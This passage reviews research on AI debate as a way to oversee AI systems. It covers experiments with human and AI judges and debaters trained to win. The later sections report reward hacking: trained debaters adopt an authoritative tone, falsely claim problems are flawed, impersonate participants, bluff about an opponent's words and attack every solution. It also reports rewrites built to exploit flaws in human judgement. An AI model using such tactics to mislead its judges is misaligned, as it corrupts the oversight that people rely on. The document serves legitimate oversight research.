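Confidence is therefore a useful signal, but it may fail on the questions that matter most here, since people who think the ball costs 10 cents are often very sure of it. The debaters in that experiment also weren't trained against a confidence threshold. A debater trained against one would learn to make judges feel certain. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, leaves open whether weighting judgements by confidence would improve training. Organisers could discount particular verdicts, or discount judges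 whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

Debaters can also admit ignorance if they justify it, as in Irving and colleagues' Go example. Organisers would notice if debaters did this so often that debate became useless. But they might not notice a debater claiming to know something it doesn't, if the opponent couldn't convince the judge that the debater should have admitted ignorance.

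## Experiments with human judges who start from the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether AI debate can lead people to give up a wrong answer. The 507 participants first said what they believed about a technology. Most then read a debate about it, and the researchers compared their answers before and after.

The debates covered ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each one, the researchers wrote a true general statement and a false one, then ten pairs of narrower statements. One of the false general statements is that nobody has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Someone who believes this will probably also believe that the US government looked into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and gave up because they weren't viable.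 The true narrower statement is that the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

Each participant chose between the two general statements, then between two of the narrower ones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half the judges in each experiment held the false general belief. The narrower answer agreed with this belief only about two thirds of the time.

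Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, then debated the narrower statements. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and they wrote each turn at the same time, so neither could see the other's latest argument. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the American ban kept it off profitable routes across the country. The dishonest debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

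Other participants took part in a consultancy, in which an AI adviser with no opponent argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each experiment.

| What the judges did | Number | Before | After | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
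| Consulted one adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.37 |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote after a debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

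The $p$-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Carro and colleagues raised their $p$-values to account for running many tests, and counted a result as significant if the raised value was below 0.05.

### Who changed their minds

Of the 92 people who simply read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Accuracy rose most among judges who held the false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they still chose the falsehood more often than the truth. With only 45 such judges, their true accuracy after the debate could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 59%. Accuracy among judges who held the true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

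After the consultancy, nearly equal numbers of people switched to the correct answer and away from it, so accuracy hardly changed. Confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in any other single-judge experiment. Among people who read a debate, it rose from 58 to 68. Hearing from an unopposed adviser seems to have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the effect of debate. That group happened to start well below the others, and people who are partly guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they answer again. The two discussion groups also read debates and answered again before discussing anything. With them included, 48.5% of the 324 people were right before the debate and 58.6% were right after it, a gain of about 10 points. Of these people, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it.

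The questions may also have suited the honest side. In all ten topics, the true general statement is that somebody has already done something, so one example can refute the falsehood. For instance, the honest debater only had to mention Concorde. No single example settles the ice cube question as neatly. The dishonest debater also had to stay consistent with the general falsehood throughout, even where a vaguer position would have been easier to defend. On the other hand, the judges couldn't look anything up or ask questions, so they couldn't check whether the honest debater's facts were real.

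### Voting and discussion

In the voting experiments, Carro and colleagues simulated the votes. They formed groups of three people who had separately read the same debate and worked out what each group would have decided. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the best result for human judges, at 65.3%.

This is close to what the theory of juries predicts. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 63% of the time. As expected, voting didn't help groups where most members held the false general belief. Their weighted vote was right 44.4% of the time after the debate, no better than the individuals in the first experiment.

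Discussing the debate with other judges didn't improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes in a chat room, with a researcher encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, though their confidence rose by five points. The puzzle groups studied by Trouche and Claidière did far better, but in those groups anyone who had solved the problem could prove the answer to the rest, whereas a judge who correctly believes that the US banned supersonic flights can only repeat what the debater said.

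### Did the lesson carry over?

In the second experiment in the table, people read a debate on one narrow question and then answered another about the same technology. For example, after reading about American policy, they might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second.

Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. The evidence for that is weak, since the accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing ($p = 1.0$ after correction). They also point out that this accuracy was almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about. But with groups this small, the real difference could be as much as 15 points in favour of either group. The result therefore doesn't show whether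 people learned anything from the debate that applies beyond the question they read about.

### The same debates before AI judges

These debates helped weaker AI models much less than they helped people. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges without assigning them a belief, most were already accurate and had little room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

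To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers then instructed the models to hold the false general belief.

| Judge with the false general belief | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

A model told to believe something may not be much like a person who believes it. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some models may have followed the first instruction more faithfully than the second. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave models whole personalities based on their human participants, and those models judged debates more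 accurately than the people did (78.5% against 70.1%). Carro and colleagues suggest the two studies differ because their own instructions overrode more of what the models knew.

Carro and colleagues also found that, in panels of AI judges that were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave way more often than judges in a mistaken one. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time, though this difference wasn't significant after statistical correction. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

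The pattern reversed when the panels mixed several models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges switched to the majority's answer, compared with 27.8% of mistaken ones. The earlier result is therefore a reason not to let copies of one model deliberate with each other. It provides little evidence about whether falsehoods are more persuasive to people, whose discussions changed about as many answers for the better as for the worse.

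### Claims people already argue about

Many more people have strong feelings about COVID-19, the subject Rahman and colleagues chose, than about exascale computing. The team screened 650 Americans and picked 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. These 68 people judged claims, such as the one about cloth and surgical masks, that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them between rounds.

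| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The paper's abstract gives much more prominence to 15.2 and 4.7, the margins by which debate beat consultancy. These are easy to mistake for gains, but half of the larger margin exists because mainstream judges got worse when they consulted a single adviser. The smaller margin may be due to chance. Its $p$-value is given as 0.2 in the main text but as below 0.01 in a caption.

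Sceptical judges were initially right about 62% of the claims, only two points below the mainstream group, so a judge's general outlook was evidently a poor predictor of whether they would be wrong on a given claim. Sorting the debates by the judge's initial answer, rather than by group, better shows what debate does for people who start from the wrong answer. Judges began with the wrong answer in 165 debates and ended with the right one in 74 of them (45%). They began with the right answer in 283 debates and ended with the wrong one in 43 of them (15%).

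Judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it less often the more confident they were. They corrected it 62% of the time if they were unsure of it, 50% if they were moderately sure and 33% if they were very sure.

A single adviser arguing for the truth without an opponent did better than this, and judges who had started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time. But an unopposed adviser arguing for a falsehood also persuaded 51% of the judges who had started with the right answer. An opponent therefore makes it much harder to mislead people, but also makes it harder for an honest debater to convince them of a surprising answer.

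### How many wrong starts a debate can overcome

These figures give a rough idea of when a plausible falsehood would beat the truth. Suppose a share $w$ of the judges start with the wrong answer. Among Carro and colleagues' 324 readers, 35% of those who started wrong switched to the right answer and 16% of those who started right switched away from it. At those rates, the share of judges who side with the truth after the debate is

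$$0.84\,(1-w) + 0.35\,w.$$

This drops below one half once more than about 69% of judges start with the wrong answer. With the rates from Rahman and colleagues' debates, the threshold is about 87%.

If 80% of people think at first that the water level falls when the ice cube melts, the true answer would win about 45% of the verdicts at the first set of rates, so training would teach the false answer. At the second set, the true answer would win 53%, and training would teach it instead. The experiments aren't precise enough to show which set is more accurate. In Trouche and colleagues' test with written arguments for both sides, the share of people who corrected themselves falls between the rates in the two sets.

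The calculation assumes that people are equally easy to correct on every question, which is probably too optimistic. When nearly everyone gets a question wrong, it is often because the wrong answer feels obvious, and Rahman and colleagues' most confident judges were the hardest to correct.

### Judges who already know what the AI thinks

A judge can also start from the wrong answer because an AI system gave it to them. People who know a system is usually right have good reason to believe it, but they still have to notice when it's wrong.

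*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 106 British freelancers. Each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4.

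GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, so after about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. One reason may be that the lists were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

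On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The freelancers' explanations give this some support, since several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as confirmation.

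But some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer one time in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who begins 75% sure and finds nothing wrong should then be about 79% sure, even if their answer is wrong, since they can't tell that it is. The freelancers also ended up less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research was of some use. Their mistake was to raise their confidence more than such a weak search justified. One participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer said they could have put their confidence at 100%.

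A smaller preliminary experiment came closer to debate than the main one, which didn't involve any. In it, 192 people answered similar questions with the help of an older model, GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who could only chat with the model got 69% right. People who also read one short argument for each answer got 73%. This was a weak test of debate, because the arguments were short and neither replied to the other.

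### A simpler explanation for an earlier success

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging result from 2022. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who talked to an unreliable AI model answered hard questions better than the model did alone or people did without it. This seemed to show that ordinary people could question an AI system and work out when to believe it.

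Recchia and colleagues propose a less impressive explanation, that many people may have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise gone along with the model. In the transcripts from a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent no messages at all.

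A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can do better than either would alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose the person knows 30 answers out of 100 and the model gets 60% of any set right. Copying the model on the other 70 questions gets 42 of them right, for a total of 72, compared with 60 for the model alone. As models improve, however, the person knows fewer answers that the model doesn't, and the strategy becomes plain deference.

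The transcripts don't prove this explanation. Harder questions may lead people both to send more messages and to get more answers wrong. The pattern also didn't appear on the study's other task, which asked about long stories that people didn't have time to read. Still, the explanation is a good reason to ask whether judges in a debate experiment do better than they would by simply believing the AI.

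Human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments did badly compared with the larger AI models used as judges. Those models picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, while people picked it about 59% of the time afterwards. Asking one of those models would therefore have been a more reliable way to get the right answer, but this doesn't justify deferring to them on questions whose answers nobody can check.

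### The suspect most readers accuse

Liu and colleagues tested judges on detective stories and chose each false answer for its plausibility. The stories came from a website where readers vote on who did it. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect with the largest number of guilty votes minus innocent votes.

In each six-turn debate, both sides described the case, made their accusations and then replied to each other, using only facts from the story. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the person they thought was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. In most of the debates, one side's arguments had been rewritten in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewritten arguments were sometimes the honest side's and sometimes the dishonest side's.

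The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was individually significant, because only about a fifth of the participants saw each one. Presentation therefore affects verdicts overall, though it isn't clear which style has the most effect.

An honest debater can use the same techniques, but Liu and colleagues never tested debates in which both sides used them. If both did, the effects might cancel out, or the techniques might favour the falsehood if they work better for an answer that the judge already finds plausible. The 8.6-point effect also comes from selected debates, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and pushed none of them the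 other way. Training a debater would involve similar selection, with many more attempts.

Participants chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as a large effect of speaking order. However, there were only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The culprits may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the honest side spoke first.

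Of the 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used the rewriting, 48% had sided with that side, compared with 63% of everyone else. Recognising a trick may help people resist it, but participants were asked about the rewriting after they gave their verdict, so they may also have been quicker to find fault with the side they had already rejected.

Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time. The others, who wrote about things like motive and opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This resembles Bretz's success with the pebbles in the scablands, but it doesn't show that telling judges to look at physical evidence would help, since the stories may have been written so that such evidence identifies the culprit.

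### What nobody has tested

Earlier experiments with human judges mostly used reading comprehension. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Results were better when debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy under those conditions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI models debate questions about such texts, and human judges answered up to 88% correctly. These judges lacked information that a debater could supply by quoting the text. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most in this situation, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

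None of these studies uses many questions like the one about the ice cube, where the truth is technical and counterintuitive. Carro and colleagues' topics are unfamiliar, but their questions take no reasoning to understand. The COVID-19 claims are more contested than difficult, and detective stories are easy to follow. Recchia and colleagues' questions on law and surgery are technical enough, but their main experiment had no debates. OpenAI's 2019 physics debates came closest, but the team was trying out rules, not measuring how often the correct answer won.

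The judges in these experiments also ruled on whole debates. Recursive debate should most help judges whose first impression is wrong, but hardly anyone has measured whether it does.

Most of these results fall well short of the 90% accuracy that Barnes and colleagues wanted. Human judges reached about 59% after reading debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments, 65% with weighted voting and 70% on the COVID-19 claims. In the detective stories, they were correct about half the time. Only the judges in the reading experiments came close to 90%, and they didn't start with an intuition that the debate had to overcome.

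The truth could win often on average and still lose on the questions that training would exploit, so researchers would have to measure how often it wins on each question. They would need about 780 verdicts on a question to have a good chance of distinguishing a 45% win rate from an even contest. Rahman and colleagues collected fewer than four verdicts per claim.

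## Experiments with AI judges and with debaters trained to win

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can give. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran 512 debates per training step. Barnes and colleagues wanted a person to spend at most ten minutes on each verdict. At ten minutes each, the verdicts for one step would take 85 hours, and those for 100 steps would take more than four years of full-time work. Wells and colleagues therefore used an AI judge. They assume that developers would first adjust such a judge to agree with people on a small set of debates.

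An AI judge may not have the intuitions that mislead people. Most of the models Carro and colleagues tested were already right about technologies that half the human judges were wrong about. But AI judges have weaknesses of their own, such as a preference for longer answers, and they can reject a correct answer because they couldn't have worked it out themselves.

### Weak judges and stronger solvers

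Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker models to judge whether a stronger model's solution was correct. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote the solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and the two then exchanged arguments. For comparison, the judge also assessed the solution alone, and the solution followed by only the proposer's defence. This last condition is a mild form of consultancy, because the proposer always defends an answer it chose.

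Of the problems, 976 involved programming, and the researchers marked these by running each program on hidden tests. The other 120 were puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out from a few examples how to transform a grid of coloured squares. The table shows how often the judge's verdict was wrong.

| Debaters → judge | Task | Solution alone | With proposer's defence | With critic's first statement | Full debate |
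|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

Compared with consultancy, debate cut the error rate by 7 to 11 points for the first three pairs and by only about one point for the other two. On the researchers' main measure, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, the first three pairs gained 14 to 16 points and the other two showed no significant gain.

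Part of debate's advantage with the larger Qwen pair came from instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a counterexample itself. In consultancy, which has no critic, these instructions led the judge to overrule correct solutions. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's advantage on the main measure fell from 14 points to 7.

In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and format, at least 70% of the judge's errors were cases where it endorsed a wrong solution, even though most of the solutions were correct. In training, this is more harmful than rejecting a correct solution, because it rewards flawed work. About 40% of Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions were wrong. As judge, Opus 4.5 endorsed roughly 40% of these wrong solutions when it saw the solution alone, 70% when it also read the proposer's defence, and 47% after a full debate.

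When judges endorsed a wrong solution to a puzzle, it was usually because they accepted the proposer's rule without testing it against the puzzle's examples, and checked only that the solution followed the rule. A judge in the ice cube debate would make the same mistake by confirming that the bubble takes up room and that it escapes, without asking whether it took up any room in the water.

Opus 4.5 also had to overcome something like a plausibility disadvantage. It could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, and it rejected about a third of the correct solutions it saw without an explanation, often because it had worked out a slightly different rule. After the critic's first statement, it rejected only about 1% of correct solutions. The proposer's defence reduced these rejections nearly as much, but it also made wrong solutions much more convincing.

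This is encouraging for an honest debater whose answer looks wrong at first. But puzzle solutions are unusually easy to support, because anyone can compare the proposed rule with the examples. The judge's doubts also came from its own failed attempt at the puzzle. A judge who already has a simple story about an escaping bubble may be harder to persuade.

### Judges that follow the critic

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge did less checking after the critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done some checking of its own 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, compared with 16% to 31% with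 one.

In one of its debates, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence. So an honest debater can lose even with a decisive, easily checked counterexample.

The researchers call their condition a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026, adds olympiad mathematics and reports a benefit for five of eight pairings. In one of those five, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, scored 0.75 out of 1 on mathematics after a debate and 0.68 after consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and debate only returned its score to the solution-only level.

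The post also suggests that judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. On one measure of accuracy, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, so some of that drop would have happened anyway. But a judge that follows the critic will recognise a surprising truth only if the critic does. Here the critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

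This may also explain why later arguments made little difference. For the three pairs that benefited, the judge's verdict after reading only the critic's first statement matched its verdict after reading the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

One commenter objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, since the critic could agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues replied that their debates indeed weren't adversarial. Their results show that a second opinion from a capable model can help a weak judge, but finding out how the judge would fare against a critic rewarded for winning would require training one.

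### Training against an AI judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to defend assigned answers, right or wrong, to questions about short stories that the judge hadn't read. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but not when a single adviser practised persuading it. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explains that debaters could show the judge certified quotes from the stories, which gave it some solid evidence.

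More recent studies let the model choose its own answer, so researchers can see whether training improves the answers. The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high rewards without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. A model rewarded for convincing a judge that its mathematics is right can improve its mathematics, or learn which wrong solutions the judge accepts.

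*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study from Google DeepMind, measured this on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics contest. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on another model's verdicts. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update, as the judge. They compared three conditions.

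1. Alice solves a problem, and the judge decides whether her answer is correct.
2. Alice solves it, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge decides.
3. Alice also gets to reply to Bob before the judge decides.

One model played both Alice and Bob. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

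Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She adopted an authoritative tone, claimed that problems were flawed and pretended to be other participants. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers care more that accuracy held up as training continued. A brief peak is of little use because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

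A third turn, Alice's reply to the critique, made no difference with the normal judge. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy then held up best with a critique and a reply, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what a normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. More rounds may therefore matter most when the judge can't work out the answer, which is the situation debate is meant for. Elasky and colleagues may have seen no benefit from rebuttals partly because they didn't train their debaters.

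The extra turn improved the verdicts, but the arguments were not always what the researchers had hoped for. Against the weakened judge, Bob often bluffed about what Alice had written, and her replies became more emphatic and accusatory.

### How the critic can exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics problems, using a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Debate training raised the proposer's accuracy more than consultancy did, but less than training it on correct answers. In debates where the critic spoke twice, the judge became much less reliable after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, and sometimes to appear to agree until its final turn. The published results come from a single run of each setup.

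The proposer could keep improving while the judge got worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that receive more reward than average. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a correct solution still receives three times as much reward on average. So when a judge rules on one answer at a time, training can favor the correct answer even if it wins fewer than half of its debates, as long as the judge accepts it more often than the false alternative.

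This is probably true of most judges for an ordinary mathematics problem, but it may not be for the ice cube. Suppose that when each answer faces the best available criticism, the judge accepts "it stays the same" 20% of the time and "it falls" 40% of the time. Training will then teach the model to say that the water level falls. A critic that weakens both answers equally does not correct this.

Wells and colleagues blame the critic's behaviour on the rules, which rewarded it only for rejections and always gave it the last word. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same rules applied to Bob in the second of DeepMind's three conditions, where the judge still performed well. DeepMind's researchers point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, on which their model had little left to learn, and restricted how long it could reason. DeepMind also limited Bob to between 50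 and 150 words. Without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

Word limits are poorly suited to debates in which the correct answer is surprising. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that they keep the critic from fully explaining subtle errors, and Claidière and colleagues found that incomplete arguments persuade far fewer people.

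In a smaller experiment in the DeepMind study, Bob learned to tell which solutions were correct much more easily than he learned to convince the judge. The researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so himself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge's first assessment was too hard to change.

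Persuasion may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematics does. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, models trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, but the gap was smaller for rewards from an AI judge. They attribute this to a judge tending to make similar mistakes on many questions, whereas each piece of mathematics helps with only some. A debater could therefore learn a judge's weakness from a few problems and exploit it on many others.

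Other results are more favourable to honesty. DeepMind's researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training still brought accuracy back to about its usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training.

### Cheaper substitutes for training

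Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many attempts and keeping those the judge rates highest. For each of 28 questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about \$500 per question. A weaker model scored the results.

On programming problems, choosing the judge's favourite solutions lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. A reply also helped on grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on Lean proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones, which gives little support to the idea that the critic has to improve along with the proposer. DeepMind's researchers concluded the opposite after a preliminary experiment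 in which a critic that didn't train alongside Alice gave no benefit. Arcadia Alignment notes that its questions may have been too easy to need a better critic.

To save money, the critics wrote without reasoning privately first. They often raised several flaws, realised that each was mistaken, and only then found a real one. By then, the judge had reason to be suspicious. An honest debater might have the same problem, so one who needs to search for the flaw should do so before speaking.

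Rewards that look right in theory can also fail in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a version of prover-estimator debate with questions about long texts. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but still describe misaligned incentives.

### From mathematics and code to other questions

Reward hacking is easier to detect in mathematics and code because researchers can check the answers and see when a model's reward rises while its accuracy falls. On questions nobody can check, they would see only the rising reward, and the training would appear to have worked.

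These tasks also give an honest debater unusual advantages. A judge can try a program on a particular input or redo a line of algebra, which comes close to Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for a demonstrable answer. Even among these tasks, ease of checking matters. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics wrongly rejected a correct solution in 1% to 2% of the puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of the programming debates. The researchers think this is because a false account of what a program does can sound convincing to someone who isn't running it, while a false rule can be checked against several examples. Different models worked on the two tasks, however, which may explain some of the difference. If the researchers' explanation is right, false objections should be more common still in arguments about geology or medicine, where a judge can often test very little.

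A plausible falsehood can succeed even in mathematics. One of Elasky and colleagues' trial debates was about a problem on sharing out candy among 25 students. The proposer added the numbers from 0 to 24 and answered 300. The critic confirmed the sum, which was correct, but neither debater noticed that the problem asked for something else.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed 1,140 programming tasks from a popular test set and found problems with 646 of them. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and the last day, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the official test accepted only nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, so the test marked all three wrong. An experiment on surprising truths would be especially vulnerable to this error, because a wrong answer in the key looks the same as a correct answer that sounds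 false.

The biggest gap in these experiments is the choice of questions. The researchers chose problems that were hard enough and had reliable answers, but didn't look specifically for ones with a popular wrong answer. A model can fail a hard problem in many ways, and a judge who doesn't favour any particular wrong answer is easier to correct than one who is already sure of one.

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing this problem by telling models to hold a false belief, but a model's own misconceptions would make a better test. Researchers could collect questions on which an AI judge confidently prefers the same wrong answer before any debate, then train debaters and record how often the judge accepts the true and false answers to each question. With a judge that is slow to convince, like DeepMind's, this would show whether more training eventually leads the judge to the true answer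 or only makes it harder to move from the false one.
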